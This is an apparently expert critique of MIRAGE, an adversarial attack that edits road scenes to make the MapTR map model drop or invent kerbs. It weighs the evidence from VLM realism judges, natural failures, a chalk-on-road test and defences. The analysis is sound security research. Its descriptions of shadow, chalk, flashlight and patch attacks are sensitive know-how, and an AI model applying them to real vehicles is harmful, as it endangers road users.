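Wang and colleagues report kappas between 0.12 and 0.18 for the categories in which both judges gave mixed verdicts. They argue that kappa is known to be low when nearly all answers are the same, and that they make claims only about the ranking of the attacks, which both judges reproduce.

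For clean photographs, the reply is right. InternVL3 rejected 7 of them and Gemma 3. With those totals, kappa would be −0.02 if they had no rejection in common, 0.18 with one and 0.39 with two, so it depends on one or two pictures. (The paper's examples include a photograph that both rejected, apparently because of the word SLOW painted on the road. Gemma's answer called the lettering unnatural. InternVL3's answer objected to a "MOTS" sign, which is roughly what SLOW looks like upside down.)

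The reply doesn't work for PGD, because acceptance rates of 52% and 28% are not heavily skewed. A kappa of 0.12 to 0.18 means that the judges agreed on whether a PGD image looked fake in only 55 to 58% of cases, only slightly more than the 49% expected by chance. With the same acceptance rates, kappa could have been as high as 0.53.

The judges' verdicts can rank the attacks at these particular settings, but they are a poor guide to which MIRAGE scenes are realistic. Across all five categories, the published figures imply agreement on about 84% of the images and a kappa of about 0.65. The judges can evidently distinguish between kinds of image, but they can't consistently tell MIRAGE images apart.

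Wang and colleagues' claims also go beyond the ranking. Their abstract quotes the acceptance rates themselves, and they conclude that VLM checks would not flag MIRAGE's images even with several judges combined. However, the rates and kappas suggest that an alarm triggered whenever either judge rejected an image would catch about 30% of the MIRAGE images, with false alarms on 4.5% of the clean ones.

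### A judge that prefers to answer yes

An acceptance rate mixes two things: how well a judge can tell fakes from photographs, and how readily it calls anything fake. Signal detection theory separates them. Let $h$ be the share of fakes that a judge rejects and $f$ the share of real photographs that it rejects. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse normal distribution function again, sensitivity $d'$ and bias $c$ are

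$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(h) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right]$$

A judge that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. A positive $c$ means a preference for the answer "real".

For MIRAGE against clean photographs, InternVL3 has $h = 0.201$ and $f = 0.035$, which gives a sensitivity $d'$ of about 1.0 and a bias $c$ of about 1.3. Gemma's values are about 1.2 and 1.6. Both judges distinguish the two sets to some extent but are strongly biased towards accepting images. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would reject about 70% of the MIRAGE images, but also about 30% of the clean ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 7 rejected clean photographs for InternVL3 and 3 for Gemma. Still, a large part of the 80 to 84% acceptance rate for MIRAGE images is due to these two models' thresholds for accepting an image.

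Other VLMs set the threshold between real and fake differently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the same faces they had earlier shown to 1,667 adults. The adults had hardly any bias at any age, while the models' bias, $c$, ranged from −1.10 to 1.45. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged 68% of the real photographs to be fake, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick judged 91% of the portraits made with ChatGPT to be real. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. A newer judge might well spot more MIRAGE images than the two small ones did.

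Kim and colleagues also repeated the test with different labelled examples in the prompt. Over six runs, the models changed their verdict at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. For Gemma-4-31B, a larger relative of one of the MIRAGE judges, the overall score hardly moved from run to run, but 29% of the individual verdicts did. A stable average can evidently hide unstable verdicts. (Wang and colleagues' prompt contained no labelled examples, and faces are a different task from roads.)

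### VLM judges on road scenes, and against people

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. The study used six editing programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day driving photographs, then had three larger VLMs judge the results. GPT-4o accepted 72% of the edited images, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 44%. Gemini also accepted the highest share of real bad-weather photographs (99.4%), so it was not simply stricter overall. The same edits would have looked much less convincing if Gemini had been the only judge.

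The kappas between pairs of judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 on edited images and from 0.13 to 0.33 on real ones. The edited images varied widely in quality, with acceptance rates from 24% for the worst program to 95% for the best. This variety makes agreement easier, as does pooling the MIRAGE categories. Nearly all the real photographs passed, and their kappas were about as low as those in the MIRAGE study. Ruck and colleagues, who also had no human raters, found nearly the same order of editing programs whichever judges they used. They recommend using the scores for rankings and not as absolute measures of quality, which supports Wang and colleagues' reply.

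Two other 2026 studies did compare VLMs with people, though not on road scenes. For *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators, five people and several VLMs answered 5,924 yes-or-no questions about generated pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the people on 85% of the questions (kappa 0.64), and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 80%.

*ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a VLM's overall ratings matched people's about as well as people matched one another, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.68. On visual artefacts, however, the VLM agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, and it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. The faults left in MIRAGE images are probably of this sort, so human raters might accept fewer of these images than the two models did.

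### Real-looking, possible and still the same road

A scene counts as a semantic attack if the image looks real, the change could physically happen, and the correct map has stayed the same. Even a perfect judge of photographs would settle only the first condition. A scene can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as some invented scenes show.

| Scene | Looks real | Could happen | True kerb visible to a person |
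|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow of a building, kerb visible inside it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow that points towards the sun | Probably | No | Yes |
| Wet road from which the generator left out the kerb | Yes | Yes, on another road | No |
| Shadow so dark that the kerb disappears | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speckle on every pixel | No | No | Yes |

Only the building's shadow clearly meets all the criteria. The very dark shadow is a borderline case. A map that omits the kerb is wrong and puts the car in danger, but a human driver might miss the kerb too.

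The VLM study mainly addresses the first column. Its prompt includes a question about whether shadows and surfaces are physically consistent, but a judge doesn't get the time of day, the sun's direction or the neighbouring views. The judge also doesn't get the original photograph or the true map, so a convincing image of a road without its kerb should pass.

The paper prints verdicts for two MIRAGE images, and neither image shows much sign of shadows or wetness. Gemma's description of the accepted image mentions diffuse light on an overcast day, and neither judge notes a conspicuous shadow or a wet surface. In the rejected image, both judges report something like an overlay on the right side, which Gemma describes as semi-transparent and geometric. Two examples prove nothing about the other 197, but an attacker could not reproduce a geometric overlay with water or a canopy.

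### Is the kerb still there?

The defence results give some indirect evidence that true boundaries remain visible. The median filter recovered about a third of the boundaries that MIRAGE had removed. The filter cannot add a missing kerb to an image, so most of those boundaries were presumably still in the picture. There is no such evidence for the others. They may be visible to a person but hidden from MapTR, or the generator may have blurred or erased them.

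A direct check would compare each attacked image with its original, as several studies of edited images do. Ruck and colleagues showed judges both versions and asked whether anything had changed besides the weather. Most rejections cited unrealistic weather. The best editing programs were different: 67% of the rejected images from Alibaba's Qwen and 74% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 looked realistic but had altered the content of the scene. A generator can therefore change the road in an image that still looks real, which makes the error harder to notice.

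*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes separate surveys for the two properties. In one, people rated single images for realism. In the other, they compared 108 pairs of original and edited images and decided whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. Even on this coarse question, two thirds of the participants agreed on only 87 pairs. They considered the road unchanged in 64 of these and changed in 23. An automatic check of the road layout wrongly approved 3 of the 23 and wrongly rejected 16 of the 64.

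Other checks are stricter about what an edit may change. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), a method for editing driving scenes, keeps an image with an object removed only if it passes both a VLM check and an edge comparison. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which generates test images for vision models, online workers checked whether edited driving scenes still had the same roads, vehicles and pedestrians. In a separate set of 300 classification images, they found one that no longer matched its original label.

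Maps need a finer check than any of these, because an error of even half a metre in a kerb's position matters. One option is to project the true map lines into each attacked image, using the known camera positions, and have people mark where a line no longer follows a visible kerb. The nuScenes annotations and camera data make this possible for every scene in the MIRAGE tests.

### Measures of appearance and light

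We can't answer any of these questions with PSNR, as the earlier example of a cloud and a shadow showed. Wang and colleagues also don't say which reference image they used to calculate MIRAGE's PSNR values.

A common alternative is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two sets of pictures. A low value means the generated set resembles the real one overall. But a single missing kerb hardly changes it, and it can't be used to score an individual image. Wang and colleagues don't report it. Ruck and colleagues used a related distance and found that its results sometimes contradicted their judges' decisions. By that measure, even the best night-time edits were at least 65 times as far from real night photographs as other real night photographs were, yet the judges accepted 96% of those edits. The researchers suspect that the distance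 mainly reflects overall colour and brightness.

*LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which presents a system for editing driving videos, evaluates its results with FID for realism, a separate score for preserved structure, and ratings from 26 people. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) includes a larger human study of simulated road scenes with shadows, reflections and other disturbances. One hundred people looked at each picture for three seconds and rated how natural it seemed. Simulated images averaged 3.89 out of 5 and real photographs 3.98. Such a study needs real photographs as a baseline, since even they average below 5. The simulator places the lane lines, so their true positions are known regardless of the shadows.

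Geometry is a better test than opinion of whether a shadow is physically possible. The date, time and place of a recording determine where the sun stood. With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, a lamp post 5 metres tall casts a shadow of about 6 metres, and all shadows on level ground point the same way. A shadow should also darken paint and asphalt by roughly the same factor. Where two camera views overlap, the same piece of road should be equally dark in both. None of these checks requires a trained judge, but the MIRAGE study doesn't include them.

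Less realistic images may also do more damage. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation*, the editing method whose images people found least realistic caused the most driving errors, and the paper suggests that the odd appearance may have misled the driving models. Wang and colleagues average both damage and acceptance over all MIRAGE images, so the damage could come largely from images that were not accepted. The relevant measure for a real road is how many boundaries disappear in the scenes that both judges accept, and the study's existing data should be enough to calculate it.

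## Do the same failures occur on real roads, with and without an attacker?

MapTR also makes mistakes on unaltered photographs. Wang and colleagues ran it on the 6,008 samples of the nuScenes test split, where a sample is one moment seen by all six cameras. In 5,860 of them (97.5%), MapTR missed at least one road boundary or lane divider. On average, it missed 2.60 boundaries per sample.

Most of these misses, such as a line that stops a little short, are harmless because the planner can handle them. To find the serious ones, Wang and colleagues picked out the 50 worst samples of each of three kinds: mostly missing elements, mostly false elements, and a mixture of both. They ran the planner from their attack tests on the resulting maps. The planned path left the road in 12 of the 50 samples with mostly missing elements (24%) and 14 of the 50 mixed samples (28%). Wang and colleagues give no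 rate for the samples with mostly false elements.

The paper describes these rates as smaller than MIRAGE's but "on a similar order". MIRAGE's rates were 52% for removal and 15% for injection, but those are averages over randomly chosen scenes, including easy ones. Each natural group is the worst 0.8% of the test split. If the 26 off-road samples were the only ones, the natural rate over the whole split would be 0.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody ran the planner on the other samples, but we can't estimate how much higher from the selected groups.

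The 50 samples in a group may not come from 50 different places. Because nuScenes samples are only half a second apart, one difficult junction could supply a large part of a group. The paper also has two definitions of leaving the road, and the natural and attack rates may use different ones.

The best estimate of the off-road rate for random scenes without an attack is still the figure of about 3% from AdvPatch's injection test. Lou and colleagues measured 10% on forks and merges. MIRAGE's removal attack raises the rate well above either figure.

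Selecting the worst samples also doesn't show why MapTR failed on them. The scene may have been dark, a lorry may have hidden the kerb, or the junction may have been complicated. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 samples contained a strong shadow or a wet road, so these failures don't establish that MapTR is naturally prone to the errors that MIRAGE is meant to find.

### Twenty minutes of driving

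Wang and colleagues looked for such conditions in their own recordings. They mounted a 360-degree camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3, about 1.45 metres above the ground, and drove through urban and suburban streets for about 20 minutes. The car's own driver assistance played no part. The drive included low sun with strong shadows, wet surfaces, tunnels and overpasses. Software cut the footage into six views that imitate the nuScenes cameras, and MapTR processed two frames per second, about 2,400 in total.

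The researchers then picked out frames with clearly wrong maps by hand and checked them against the real road. They found boundaries missing near strong shadows, false detections on unusual surfaces, and elements assigned the wrong class.

These examples show that such errors happen, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often, or compare shadowed frames with unshadowed ones. If MapTR missed a boundary in 30% of all frames, it would miss some in shadowed frames even if shadows had no effect.

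The model would probably make many errors in this footage whatever the light, because the streets were presumably new to it and the images came from a different camera. Zheng and colleagues found that MapTR scores less than half as well on unfamiliar nuScenes streets as on familiar ones. A useful test would be to film the same street at several times of day, so that the shadows move while the kerbs and the camera stay the same.

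### Weather and camera faults

Larger tests of difficult conditions existed before MIRAGE. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Hao, Wei and colleagues, in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, presented MapBench, which covers 31 map models and variants. They applied eight kinds of simulated corruption to the camera images of the nuScenes validation set, each at three levels of severity. For corruption $i$, the *resilience rate* is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps, averaged over the three levels:

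$$RR_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} \text{mAP}_{i,l}}{3\,\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The table gives the rates for MapTR, its successor MapTRv2, and HIMap, which was the most robust camera-only model by average rate in the benchmark's main comparison.

| Condition | MapTR | MapTRv2 | HIMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 88.7% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| Fog | 76.9% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| Reduced number of colours | 70.7% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
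| Motion blur | 47.0% | 50.5% | 64.9% |
| Low light | 45.5% | 52.6% | 62.0% |
| Some cameras out of action | 29.9% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| Randomly lost frames | 28.3% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| Snow | 7.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| *Average* | 49.3% | 51.4% | 56.6% |
| *Clean mAP* | 50.3 | 61.5 | 65.5 |

Snow reduces MapTR's accuracy from 50.3 to about 4 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to snow covering the road and making the map elements unrecognisable. If so, a person might not find the kerb in the same pictures either, so this differs from a shadow with a visible kerb inside it. Low light, which more than halves MapTR's accuracy, is probably closer to what MIRAGE searches for.

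More training on the same photographs does not fix this. Training MapTR for 110 passes through the data instead of 24 raised its clean score but lowered its low-light score from about 23 to about 20, which is only 33.3% of the new clean score.

MapBench's eight camera corruptions do not include shadows or wet roads. Its "wet ground" condition affects only the laser scanner's measurements. All the corruptions are simulated, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ from real weather and faults. MapBench therefore supports the general point that these models depend heavily on good viewing conditions, but it does not test the particular changes that Wang and colleagues describe.

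Photographs taken in real rain come closer. *SatMap* (2026), a paper on adding satellite images to map models, reports nuScenes results by weather. MapTR, trained for 110 passes, scored 62.1 in sunshine, 60.5 under cloud and 52.8 in rain. The 15% drop from sunshine to rain is much smaller than the drop under most of the simulated corruptions. Wet asphalt can account for only part of the drop, since rain also dims the light and puts drops on the lens, and the rainy scenes may show harder streets. *End-to-End Generation of City-Scale Vectorized Maps by Crowdsourced Vehicles* (2025) also found that maps from a single vehicle get worse in rain and at night.

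Newer models hold up better. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MapBench tests with MapTracker. On the original nuScenes split, the model's score fell from 76.1 on clean data to an average of about 53 under corruption, or 69.1% of its clean accuracy. On a split with separate training and test streets, it fell from 40.3 to about 26, or 65.7%. Moving to unfamiliar streets lowered the model's score more than the average corruption did, which is another reason to interpret errors in the researchers' own footage cautiously.

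MapTracker's memory of earlier frames did not protect it against losing a camera. When Kim and colleagues blacked out the front camera, its score on unfamiliar nuScenes streets fell from 40.3 to 23.0. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the same fault lowered its score by only 10%, so the harm from a fault evidently depends on the dataset as well as the model.

Two other studies, *MSC-Bench* (2025) and *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025), examined sensor failure by corrupting camera data, laser-scanner data or both in models that combine them. According to *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a benchmark of how steady predicted maps are from frame to frame, the usual metrics measure only single-frame accuracy. They can therefore penalise each missing frame equally whether a kerb vanishes for one frame or for three seconds, though the longer gap is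 far more dangerous.

### Driver assistance on public roads

Cars on sale have had related problems, although public records rarely identify a single cause. In the clearest case involving shadows, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in 2018 that a Tesla Model 3 with driver assistance switched on had slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles. Seven of these events coincided with tree shadows on the road. This suggests that shadows may have contributed, but trees line many roads, and the report didn't include how often the car passed a shadow without slowing.

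In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after 354 complaints about sudden braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Drivers can report that a car braked for no apparent reason, but not what its software detected. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In all four, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system had been in use in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

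In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the wedge-shaped area between a motorway and an exit lane and hit the barrier at its end. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the steering to limitations of the car's vision software, and also cited the driver's distraction. The crash happened at a fork, a road layout that MapTR often draws wrongly even without an attack.

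None of these cases involves tyre marks, a wet road or MapTR. The software that detects vehicles and other obstacles can also cause sudden braking. The cases make it plausible that the appearance of a road can mislead a production system, but we can't tell from them whether its map was wrong.

### Chalk on a closed road

To reproduce an attack physically, Wang and colleagues used a private university road closed to traffic. They drove along it once with the 360-degree camera, took a frame from the recording and ran MIRAGE on it twice, once to remove map elements and once to inject a boundary. This time they guided the search with the text "patterns on the ground". The optimised images had faint patterns on the road ahead of the car.

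Two team members then copied the main shapes onto the asphalt in pavement chalk. They roughly matched the shapes' outline, position and size, but not their texture, colour or edge softness. The team drove through again and ran MapTR on the new images.

| Goal | Map from MIRAGE's images | Map from the chalked road |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | All road elements gone | Central divider gone, both boundaries still present |
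| Injection | Dense web of false boundaries | False pedestrian crossing around the car, fragment of a false boundary on the right |

The chalk had a much weaker effect than the digital images. The removal attack still erased the central divider, which is a serious error. The injection attack was meant to add a boundary, but it mainly produced a false crossing, and Wang and colleagues call the boundary fragment subtle. They count both attacks as successes because the first made elements disappear and the second made elements appear, as intended.

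That criterion is generous for a model that misses something in 97.5% of ordinary samples. MapTR's output can change between two drives along the same road because the car is half a metre further left or a cloud has passed. It is also unclear how similar the light was. The second drive took place "in the same lighting window" according to the description of the procedure, but at a different time of day according to a later paragraph.

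Repeated passes would separate the effect of the chalk from this variation. Suppose the team films one pass with chalk and one without, and MapTR loses the divider in exactly one of them. If chalk makes no difference, there is still a 50% chance that the loss falls on the chalked pass. With ten passes of each kind, and the divider lost in nine chalked passes and one clean one, the probability of a split at least that favourable to the attack is

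$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{101}{184{,}756} \approx 0.0005$$

This assumes that the passes are independent and that chalked and clean passes alternate. If each kind were filmed in its own block, the sun would move between them.

Even a convincing result of this kind would not show whether MIRAGE's pattern matters. Any bright lines on the asphalt might confuse MapTR, and chalk across a painted divider might simply make the paint harder to recognise. The experiment lacks a control that uses an arbitrary drawing with the same amount of chalk in the same area. If that drawing removed the divider from the map just as often, MIRAGE's search for a pattern would have added nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists despite "substantial implementation error" in the copied pattern, but without this control, the same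 observation could mean that the pattern's details are irrelevant.

The study also didn't reproduce a shadow or a wet surface, the two changes central to the paper's main argument. Chalk is closer to the painted marks that earlier researchers used against lane detectors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is more conspicuous than the faint textures in MIRAGE's images. They chose it because it is easy to see and comes off quickly. That was sensible for a test on a real road, but a shadow from a tarpaulin on poles or a wet patch from a few buckets of water would have been just as easy to remove.

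Wang and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and leave controlled tests in several places to future work. Its one useful observation is that chalk on a road coincided with the loss of a divider from MapTR's map. Lou and colleagues' trials, with eight scenes for each attack, are stronger evidence that someone can mislead MapTR from the roadside, though they used flashlights and printed patches rather than chalk.

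### Safety or security?

A manufacturer has a safety problem if a tree's shadow causes a car to leave a kerb out of its map, and also a security problem if somebody puts up a canopy to cast the same shadow. The image and the wrong map may be identical, but the car industry deals with the two cases under different standards.

ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when no part is broken but the function isn't good enough for some situation. The shadow would be a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns a weakness in the software into dangerous behaviour. Engineers have to look for such conditions, including unknown ones, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats.

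Those threats come under ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under this standard, engineers describe what an attacker might do, then rate the possible damage and how feasible the attack is. One common way to rate feasibility considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker needs, and how long they have access to the target. A manufacturer can reasonably treat a canopy attack as a threat to the integrity of the map because it corrupts data the vehicle relies on, even though the canopy doesn't touch the vehicle's electronic systems, which are the standard's main focus.

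The difference matters because engineers can estimate how often natural failures occur and decide whether that rate is acceptable, but an attacker can cause failures deliberately. Suppose a shadow whose shape causes a mapping error occurs at one in a million bends. A fleet that drives round ten million bends a day meets it about ten times a day, in scattered places and mostly at harmless moments. An attacker who can reproduce the shadow can choose a bend above a steep drop, where every car with the same software may make the same mistake, however rarely the shadow occurs naturally.

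A scene found by MIRAGE is useful for safety work if it can occur naturally, even if no attacker could reproduce it, because it gives engineers a triggering condition to test on a real road. However, the search looks for the most damaging scene within its limits and does not show how common that scene is. Engineers would still have to estimate its frequency from ordinary driving, and they can't do so from the 150 selected samples or the hand-picked frames.

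For security work, feasibility matters much more than rarity. Chalk is cheap, and two people can apply it by hand. But the team also had MapTR's weights, two large graphics processors, and a recording of the road from the same camera they later targeted. An attacker would need an equivalent of each, or a pattern that works without them.

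## Which defences could catch a misleading but plausible scene?

Cleaning up the camera image does little about a shadow that is really on the road. In the MIRAGE paper, Wang and colleagues propose, but do not test, four other defences: training on altered scenes, checking that successive frames agree, comparing the cameras with LiDAR (a laser scanner) or radar, and checking whether shadows fit the position of the sun. A car could also compare its predicted map with a stored one, or drive more cautiously when the map is doubtful.

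Other researchers have tested some of these defences, but against bad weather, broken sensors or roadside lights rather than MIRAGE's scenes. Any estimate of how well they would work against those scenes is therefore partly guesswork.

### Training on difficult scenes

If a model fails on certain scenes, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. Lou and colleagues tried this against the symmetry bias. They took a trained MapTR, trained it for ten more passes on the 2,471 asymmetric frames in the training set, and repeated their attacks on the same 100 test frames. Planning failures are unreachable goals for road straightening and unsafe trajectories for the early turn. (The "before" figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those of the main test.)

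| Condition | Boundary AP: before / after | Planning failures: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.9 / 52.7 | 27% and 10% / not reported |
| Road straightening, flashlight | 40.1 / 46.7 | 44% / 33% |
| Road straightening, patch | 37.7 / 41.8 | 44% / 41% |
| Early turn, flashlight | 46.4 / 49.7 | 26% / 21% |
| Early turn, patch | 45.2 / 49.5 | 17% / 18% |

Only one change in planning failures is convincing, the drop of 11 frames for the flashlight. The others are small enough to be chance. The straightening patch also lowers the fine-tuned model's boundary AP by 10.9 points, almost as much as the 11.2 points it took off the original's, so the fine-tuned model scores higher under attack mostly because it scores higher without the attack.

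The missing figure in the first row matters. If fine-tuning lowered the share of unreachable goals without an attack from 27% to 20%, the flashlight would still add 13 failures, compared with 17 before, and most of the improvement would be unrelated to resisting attacks.

The fine-tuning targeted boundaries, but on clean images lane dividers gained 9.4 points and boundaries only 3.8. Perhaps the gains came from extra training in general, or from more time on streets that reappear in the validation set. Ten extra passes over randomly chosen frames would have been a useful control.

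A less demanding approach is to alter the training images at random, which is called augmentation. Hao and colleagues trained MapTR with different kinds of augmentation and measured its average resilience rate under their simulated corruptions. Random changes to brightness and colour raised the rate from 41.1% to 49.3%. Rotating the images lowered it to 38.1%, and flipping them lowered it to 38.7%.

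The brightness-and-colour version scores exactly the same as standard MapTR, so the standard training recipe evidently includes this augmentation. If Wang and colleagues attacked the public weights, as seems likely, MIRAGE deleted more than half the boundaries from the output of a model trained with it. This isn't very surprising, because the augmentation changes a whole image at once, whereas a shadow adds a new edge across the road.

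*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* comes closer to the problem, but it tests lane detectors. Its 94 simulated road scenes cover 14 kinds of misleading appearance, each at five strengths. Detectors lost 5.27% of their accuracy on average, and shadows caused the largest loss, 7.20%. Training on harder examples, built from the regions a detector attends to most and least, improved robustness by 4.23%.

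If the two averages are on the same scale, the method recovers most of the loss. But these disturbances came from a fixed set, and nobody searched for new ones that fool the retrained detectors.

Adversarial training includes that search. Applied to MIRAGE, it would solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.5} L\big(f_\theta(G(z(x)+\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the map model with weights $\theta$, $x$ the photographs, $y$ their true map, $z(x)$ their latents and $G$ the generator. The inner search finds the worst scene near each photograph, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the model maps that scene correctly.

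The inner search takes eight minutes on two processors for each sample, so attacking all of the roughly 28,000 training samples once would take about 7,500 processor-hours. The formula requires repeating the search in all 24 training passes, which would take about 180,000 processor-hours. Generating a single attacked set of the size that Lou and colleagues used for fine-tuning would take only about 660.

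Bad labels are a second difficulty. If the generator has erased a kerb from an image but the true map still contains it, training on that pair teaches the model to report kerbs that aren't visible in the image. Someone would have to check the images before training.

An attacker who knew about the training would look for a change it did not cover. In the work on image classifiers, adversarial training soon stopped attacks from a fixed generator, but not from one that kept learning. Likewise, a map model trained on MagicDrive's shadows may resist those but still fail on real shadows or those from another generator.

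### Memory of earlier frames

A kerb doesn't disappear between one frame and the next, so map models with a memory, such as StreamMapNet and MapTracker, reuse information from earlier frames. They keep features or detected elements, shift them to allow for the car's movement, and combine them with the new images.

Hao and colleagues retrained StreamMapNet with and without its memory, on a split with less overlap between training and test streets. With memory, accuracy on clean images rose from 23.8 to 28.0, and the average resilience rate rose from 47.1% to 55.5%. These figures imply an accuracy under corruption of about 16 with memory and 11 without. The gain is real, but some of the simulated faults, such as randomly lost frames, are the kind that memory should repair.

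A shadow or a chalk mark stays where it is while the car approaches. To see why this matters, suppose a memory keeps 80% of a kerb's previous raw score and adds 20% of the new one:

$$m_t = 0.8\,m_{t-1} + 0.2\,s_t$$

This example is only a sketch, because real models combine features with learned weights. Suppose the kerb has a raw score of 2, and an attack lowers the new score to −2. After one attacked frame the remembered score is 1.2, or 0.77 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is above the 0.3 threshold, so the kerb stays in the map. If the attack continues, the score falls below the threshold at the sixth frame. That takes three seconds at the nuScenes rate of two frames a second, but about half a second at the speed MapTR can run.

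The sketch also assumes that the model detected the kerb correctly at first. If the mark misleads the model from the moment the road comes into view, there is no correct boundary in memory to fall back on. A false boundary in memory can also persist for a few frames after the mark has left the car's view.

MIRAGE as it stands would probably do poorly against a model that uses several frames, since it optimises for a single moment. An attacker could instead optimise over a vehicle's whole approach, which Lou and colleagues mention as a next step for their patches. Their attacks also severely degraded VAD, which uses several frames. They don't specify whether the earlier frames contained the light or the patch, so we can't tell how much VAD's memory helped it resist the attacks.

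A separate alarm could compare successive maps and warn when a line vanishes. But MapTR misses some line in nearly every ordinary sample, and many of these gaps presumably come and go, so an alarm that reacted to every missing line would go off almost constantly. A useful alarm would have to ignore short gaps and truncated ends, and react only when a long stretch of kerb near the planned path disappears while nothing blocks the view of it.

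### LiDAR and radar

LiDAR times the echoes of its own laser pulses to measure distance, so it works without daylight and shadows don't affect it. It also measures shape, so it can detect a kerb as a small step in the ground. A painted line is flat, so LiDAR can distinguish it from the road only by how strongly it reflects the pulses.

In benchmark tests by Hao and colleagues, a LiDAR-only MapTR that combined several scans scored 64.7 on road boundaries, compared with 53.1 for the camera version. It was only slightly ahead on dividers, at 53.7 to 51.5. LiDAR should therefore be better at confirming a kerb than at confirming the line that separates a car from oncoming traffic.

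Lou and colleagues attacked two versions of the map model GeMap, one that uses only cameras and one that merges camera and LiDAR features in bird's-eye view. Each pair in the table gives the rate without the attack, then with it.

| Failure and tool | Cameras only | Cameras and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable goals, flashlight | 19 → 36% | 15 → 27% |
| Unreachable goals, patch | 19 → 39% | 15 → 26% |
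| Unsafe trajectories, flashlight | 10 → 26% | 10 → 18% |
| Unsafe trajectories, patch | 10 → 21% | 10 → 16% |

LiDAR removed 29 to 50% of the failures that the attacks added. One might hope for more, since the attacks changed only the camera images and the LiDAR data still held the true shape of the road. In the early-turn test with the flashlight, boundary AP fell by only 0.3 points, but the number of frames with unsafe trajectories rose from 10 to 18.

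A fused model learns to draw a map from camera and LiDAR data together and comes to depend on both, but it doesn't check one sensor against the other. When Hao and colleagues removed all camera images, the mAP of fused MapTR dropped by 40.0% and that of HIMap by 68.9%. Removing the LiDAR data lowered their mAP by 42.1% and 41.5%, respectively.

Training can reduce this dependence. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* combines three measures for a fused MapTR: hiding parts of the input at random, a new module for merging the sensors, and *modality dropout*, which sometimes removes one sensor's features altogether during training. No single measure raised the average share of accuracy retained by more than 2.3 points, and the merging module alone lowered it. All three together raised it from 69.5% to 79.1%. The details are more telling than the average:

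| Condition | Fused MapTR | With all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Some cameras out of action | 78.7% | 93.5% |
| Randomly lost frames | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Motion blur | 70.0% | 89.9% |
| Fog | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Snow | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Sensors out of alignment | 69.1% | 63.0% |

In this 2025 study, the model got much better at coping with missing images, but hardly any better with fog or snow. It got worse when the sensors were misaligned and so gave conflicting positions for objects. A misleading shadow also creates a conflict between sensors, because the images arrive intact but suggest the wrong map. The study's 13 conditions include neither shadows nor wet roads, so it is unclear how the model would resolve that conflict.

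Shadows don't affect LiDAR or radar, but water does affect LiDAR, so Wang and colleagues' description of both sensors as "unaffected by visual semantic changes" is too broad. Hao and colleagues list wet ground among their LiDAR corruptions because a film of water greatly weakens the echoes. A smooth wet surface reflects much of the pulse away from the scanner. The upright face of a kerb may still return a good echo, but painted lines lie flat under the water and return weaker ones. A test that adds wetness only to the camera images would overstate how much LiDAR helps on a real wet road.

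Radar works well in rain and darkness, but it resolves small shapes poorly and detects little from paint. It therefore seems to provide weak evidence for checking kerbs and very weak evidence for checking lane dividers. None of the studies discussed here tests radar with a map model.

Instead of using fusion, a system can run two separate detectors and compare their maps, but it then needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each detector independently misses a given kerb 10% of the time and falsely detects one in 5% of scenes.

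| Rule | Real kerb missing | False kerb in the map |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 5% |
| Keep a kerb if either reports it | 1% | 9.75% |
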